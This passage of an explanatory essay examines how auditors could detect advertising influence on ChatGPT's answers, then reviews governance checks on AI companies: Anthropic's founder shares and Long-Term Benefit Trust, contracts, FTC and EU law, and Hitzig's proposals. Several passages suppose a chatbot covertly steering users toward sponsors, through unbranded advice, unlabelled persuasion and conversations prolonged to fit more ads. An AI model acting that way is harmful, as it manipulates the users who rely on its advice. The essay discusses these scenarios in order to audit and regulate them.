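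### How to test answer independence

A fair test of OpenAI's promise would start by asking the same question at the same moment from pairs of ChatGPT accounts with the same history, where only one account in each pair could receive advertisements. Comparing free accounts with expensive subscriptions would not be good enough, because they may use different models. It would be better to compare free accounts that have turned off all advertisements with free accounts that have not, where that option is still available.

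Researchers could also advertise on ChatGPT themselves, because OpenAI opened its self-service advertising system to all businesses in May 2026. They could team up with a small company and advertise its product in randomly chosen weeks. If ChatGPT recommended the product more often in those weeks, the advertising would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to use the consumer website or app rather than the developer version, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the two shared on average only 12% of their cited websites when they answered the same question.

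Because ChatGPT's answers vary so much, such a test needs a lot of them. Suppose it recommends a product in a share $p_1$ of answers without advertising and $p_2$ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need roughly this many answers of each kind:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

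Researchers would need about 290 answers of each kind to detect a rise in the share from 20% to 30%, but about 6,500 to detect a rise from 20% to 22%. Even a small bias could be worth a lot of money when a billion people use the product. The researchers would also have to save whole conversations, because a sponsor could influence ChatGPT's questions as well as its final recommendations.

OpenAI could run this test far more easily than outsiders can. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes that the system prepare its material without the advertisement, then add clearly marked sponsored text. A company that built its chatbot this way could keep both versions for an auditor to compare. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), outside auditors mostly work without such access or the company's cooperation, and they have trouble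 creating test accounts that resemble real users.

Comparing even perfectly matched accounts would miss any slower influence of advertising income on how OpenAI trains ChatGPT or which version it releases, because both accounts would be using the same biased model. To detect this influence, an auditor would need to see what OpenAI rewards the model for during training and which measurements managers look at before a release. The auditor would also need the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with each question, since a few sentences in such instructions were enough to produce most of the effects in these experiments. Outsiders may get some of this access in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under rules that require independent audits and give researchers access to data.

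A single audit would also go out of date quickly. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the expensive flight less often than Wu and colleagues' results implied, most likely because OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Auditors would therefore have to ask the same questions after every major update. They would also have to compare advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise. If the advertisers' share of recommendations rose from 10% to 14% over a year while the other companies' share rose from 10% to 13%, advertising would explain at most about 1 point of the 4-point rise. It might explain none of it, since companies that are becoming more popular may also be more likely to advertise.

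The most useful comparison would be with ChatGPT's answers from before February 2026, when it had no advertisers. OpenAI may be able to run its old models again, but outsiders have only the answers people saved.

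## What could hold a company to its promises once the money pulls the other way?

An audit can catch a company breaking a promise, but someone still has to make the company stop. Suppose a new chatbot company promises never to use people's conversations to choose advertisements. It has no advertisers yet, so the promise costs it nothing and may attract users. Three years later the company takes in $5 billion a year, and breaking the promise would add $500 million. If losing angry users would cost it only $200 million, the company would still gain $300 million by breaking the promise. The chief executive who made the promise can also cancel it.

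Economists call this a commitment problem. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

$$sR \le L + qF,$$

where $R$ is revenue, $s$ is the share of revenue the promise costs, $L$ is what the company would lose in customers, $q$ is the chance that an outsider enforces the promise and $F$ is the penalty. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the penalty here has to be at least $600 million a year. If revenue doubles and customers' anger doesn't, it has to be $1.6 billion. Some executives will keep an expensive promise because they made it, but nobody needs a safeguard against them.

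Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first scaling policy in September 2023, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which likens the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely. But Ulysses had ordered his crew to tighten the ropes if he begged to be released, whereas Anthropic could undo its own commitments. It did so in February 2026, when it was a far more valuable company.

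### Founders who can outvote everyone

Super-voting shares give founders more votes than their stake would normally carry. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Zuckerberg has more than 50% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, so before going public the company created a special share, held jointly by its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters.

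Founders with voting control can't be forced by impatient investors to break a promise, but they can still choose to break it themselves. Zuckerberg controlled Meta while it was violating its privacy order and limiting action against scam advertisements, and the other shareholders could not have outvoted him.

Super-voting shares don't seem to cost investors much. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can probably demand more control, which may explain the gap. The figures also don't show whether any founder used that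 control to keep a costly promise.

Anthropic's founders can lose their special share. It disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, and if most of them can't agree on a vote, its vote follows that of the ordinary shareholders. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake. By Lichtenberg's figure of about 240 million shares each, the fifth they keep would be worth about $4 billion at the offer price of $83, so they would still have plenty of reason to care about the share price.

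### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to restrain founders as well as investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special Class T share that lets them elect four of the seven directors. The founders use their share to fill the other three seats.

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. One of the five places was empty at the time of the offering. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

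The trustees' power over Claude is indirect. They elect directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to train and release. According to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. To stop a launch, a trustee might have to replace directors, and the model could be released before then.

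The trust has also been slow to use its power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties. His side could have won an evenly split vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

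The trustees' independence is hard to judge. Weinberg and Pau report that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move was not improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must also give a board committee notice of new appointments, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei on that committee. This gives a founder a chance to object, but not a veto.

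It is also not entirely clear who can abolish the trust. Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The post by loops found no such clause in the company's charter before the offering and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

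If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree, and most of them will get richer if the company grows faster. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how effective an alliance between founders and staff can be. The trust should become stronger as founders leave, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation. Public benefit status by itself mostly protects directors who choose to be cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so a member of the public harmed by Claude could not sue on those grounds.

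Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this status could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Investors still bought it, and the price was above $83 at the end of the second day. It seems more likely that they don't expect Anthropic's caution to cost them much than that they admire it. The trust is much better than the ethics board that DeepMind got from Google, which met once, but there is no public example of the trust making Anthropic give up a large amount of money.

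### Contracts, pledges and inspectors

Anthropic's most enforceable promises are to its suppliers, who can sue if it doesn't pay. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Nobody could sue when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and bills of that size make a pause harder to contemplate.

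But Anthropic has raised enough money to be cautious for some time if it wants to. Mowshowitz says it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner says it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale. Together, these sums would cover the next year's commitments three and a half times, although the yearly bills may rise and Anthropic also has to pay its staff.

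A contract about safety needs someone independent on the other side. DeepMind had a contract with Google, but Google owned DeepMind. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is better because the attorney general doesn't work for OpenAI or own its shares. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but Stokel-Walker reports that in ordinary cases Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it's very hard to know how well such companies are governed "because they're not required to make very much public". That makes promises harder to enforce, because an attorney general first has to find out that the company has broken one.

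Audits are supposed to solve that problem, but they can fail when the company hires the auditor. In one audit the FTC had ordered, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017, although Facebook had learned about Cambridge Analytica's data in December 2015.

Auditing a chatbot's advertising is harder still. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as the difference between what a system would recommend with and without the commercial intervention:

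$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid \text{intervention}) - P(x \mid \text{no intervention}),$$

where $x$ is the promoted product. If a chatbot recommends a treadmill to 30% of people who ask about getting fit, and would have recommended it to 20% without the sponsor, the influence is 10 percentage points. An auditor can look for the brand name. But the dominant treadmill maker might pay for the advice "you should invest in a good treadmill", which mentions no brand and carries no obvious place for a label. If the chatbot repeated such advice for a year, people might come to believe that exercise requires equipment, and no single conversation would reveal why.

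The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes regular independent audits, a ban on paid influence over answers, and strict separation between the teams that optimise advertising and those that align the model. Separating the teams would make advertising less likely to influence the model by accident, but it wouldn't stop executives, who supervise both teams, from using advertising income to choose between two models.

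### Hitzig's three remedies

When Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, she rejected the choice between showing ads to everybody and serving only those who can pay. Her DT Next article, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, proposes three alternatives.

She proposes a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work, to subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers, and many states add a similar charge to electricity bills. The sum is manageable for OpenAI, because a surcharge of about 6% on everything else it sells would replace its advertising revenue.

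A business could avoid an AI surcharge by switching to a rival without one. Telephone companies can't avoid theirs because the law applies to all of them, so an AI surcharge would probably need a law too. Such a system can also deteriorate. As the revenue subject to the telephone charge shrank, the rate rose, and by 2025 it was above 35%. Even a successful surcharge would not stop a company from also selling advertisements, though it would remove the excuse that free users have no other way to pay.

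Hitzig would also accept advertising if an independent board of experts and users' representatives had binding authority over which conversations advertisers can benefit from. She points to German companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen, where workers hold up to half the seats on the supervisory board, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

Both precedents have weaknesses. On a German supervisory board, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who normally has the tie-breaking vote, and worker representatives did not prevent Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. Workers may also share the owners' interest in keeping a profitable secret. Meta's board has no control over advertising, and Meta can reject its advice on policy. It's hard to see how 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would choose representatives. Still, this is the most promising of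 her proposals, because a board with real authority could stop a harmful use of data before it began. To do that, it would need its own funding and a legally enforceable contract.

Her other proposal is a trust or cooperative that controls users' data and has a legal duty to act for them. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health records on an encrypted platform and decide whether each research project may use them. But a chatbot has to process a conversation to answer it, so the company would have the data before any trust could refuse. The trust could control later uses, such as advertising, only if the company agreed to be bound or the law forced it. Most people also wouldn't want to consider every request, and a company could offer more free messages to anyone who said yes.

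The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that going public would put OpenAI under pressure to increase revenue quickly. If so, the company would find it easier to accept any of these limits before it goes public than afterward.

### What the law can enforce

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include breaking a public promise about privacy. If OpenAI secretly let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, its own five principles would be evidence against it. The FTC has a much weaker case against a company that openly cancels a promise. It has long held that a company needs people's clear consent to apply a weaker privacy policy to data it has already collected, but the company can usually change the terms for new data by announcing the change.

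The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so $F$ in the formula above can be close to zero. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order, as the FTC did with Facebook. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways of getting money back for consumers.

The FTC's rules on hidden advertising are clearer. A company must not present an advertisement as independent advice, and FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering a chatbot's response. The unlabelled persuasion in the eBook experiment would be legally risky for a real shop in the United States. Labelling it might satisfy the rule, though labels did little to protect people in that experiment.

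In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and made money from users' engagement. In January 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies with questions about advertising. A senator's letter can embarrass a company but can't force an answer. NYU Stern also names California's SB-942 as a law to build on. It is a poor fit because it concerns labels for AI-generated images, video and audio, while someone using a biased chatbot needs to know who paid for the text.

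European law has stronger penalties. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue, so the maximum grows with the company. In the example at the start, the maximum would be $300 million. If the Commission were certain to impose it, the fine and the lost customers together would just equal the gain from breaking the promise. The largest services must also keep a public archive of their advertisements, in addition to the audits and data access that ChatGPT now has to provide.

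The act bans online platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, to target advertisements, and from using any profiles to target advertisements at children. But it defines an online platform as a service that stores users' material and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that definition, so OpenAI could argue that these bans don't cover ChatGPT even though the act's duties for very large services do. Europe's data-protection law would still generally require explicit consent to use sensitive data this way.

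The act also defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote. A company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations and make room for more advertisements would not be paid for any particular sentence. Qiu and Mei also think it unclear whether American or European advertising rules cover influence that builds up over many conversations. The Commission might be able to treat such training as a risk that a very large service has to assess and reduce, but it would need to see how the company trained the model.

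### Who else could pay

A company under less pressure to sell advertisements would need less restraining. Anthropic's $70.7 billion of commitments for the year are a useful measure of what a frontier laboratory costs, though much of the computing they cover will serve customers and bring in revenue.

Selling AI to businesses already raises money on that scale. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion over a year at the same pace. Covering Anthropic's commitments with consumer subscriptions at $20 a month would take about 295 million subscribers, a quarter as many people as use ChatGPT each week. That price is more than a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. The best versions cost $200 to $250 a month, as Hitzig complained, which is too much for many people in rich countries as well.

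Philanthropy is too small to hold AI companies to their promises unless the money comes from AI. A Fortune headline alongside Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) put America's "megagifts" for the previous year at $19.2 billion. The OpenAI Foundation controls a theoretical $180 billion, according to Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI*, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. But these fortunes are largely shares in the companies they might help restrain. If OpenAI slowed down for safety and its value halved, its foundation would have much less to give away.

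Governments have mostly planned on a smaller scale. In 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computers and data. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for large AI computing centres.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of Anthropic's commitments for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales, at the pace of Q3 2026 | $67 billion a year | 95% |
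| 100 million subscriptions at $20 a month | $24 billion a year | 34% |
| American megagifts | $19.2 billion in a year | 27% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $180 billion, once | 255% |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, at $83 a share | $70 billion, once | 99% |
| Proposed American research resource | $0.43 billion a year | 0.6% |
| European computing fund | About $23 billion, once | 33% |

A year of funding for the American programme would cover about two days of Anthropic's spending commitments. It could still do a lot of good by giving academics some independence from companies. They would not need to build a rival to Claude, because auditing a model or studying its failures costs far less than training and serving one. A government that paid for a frontier laboratory would also make its own demands, and the Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for refusing some.
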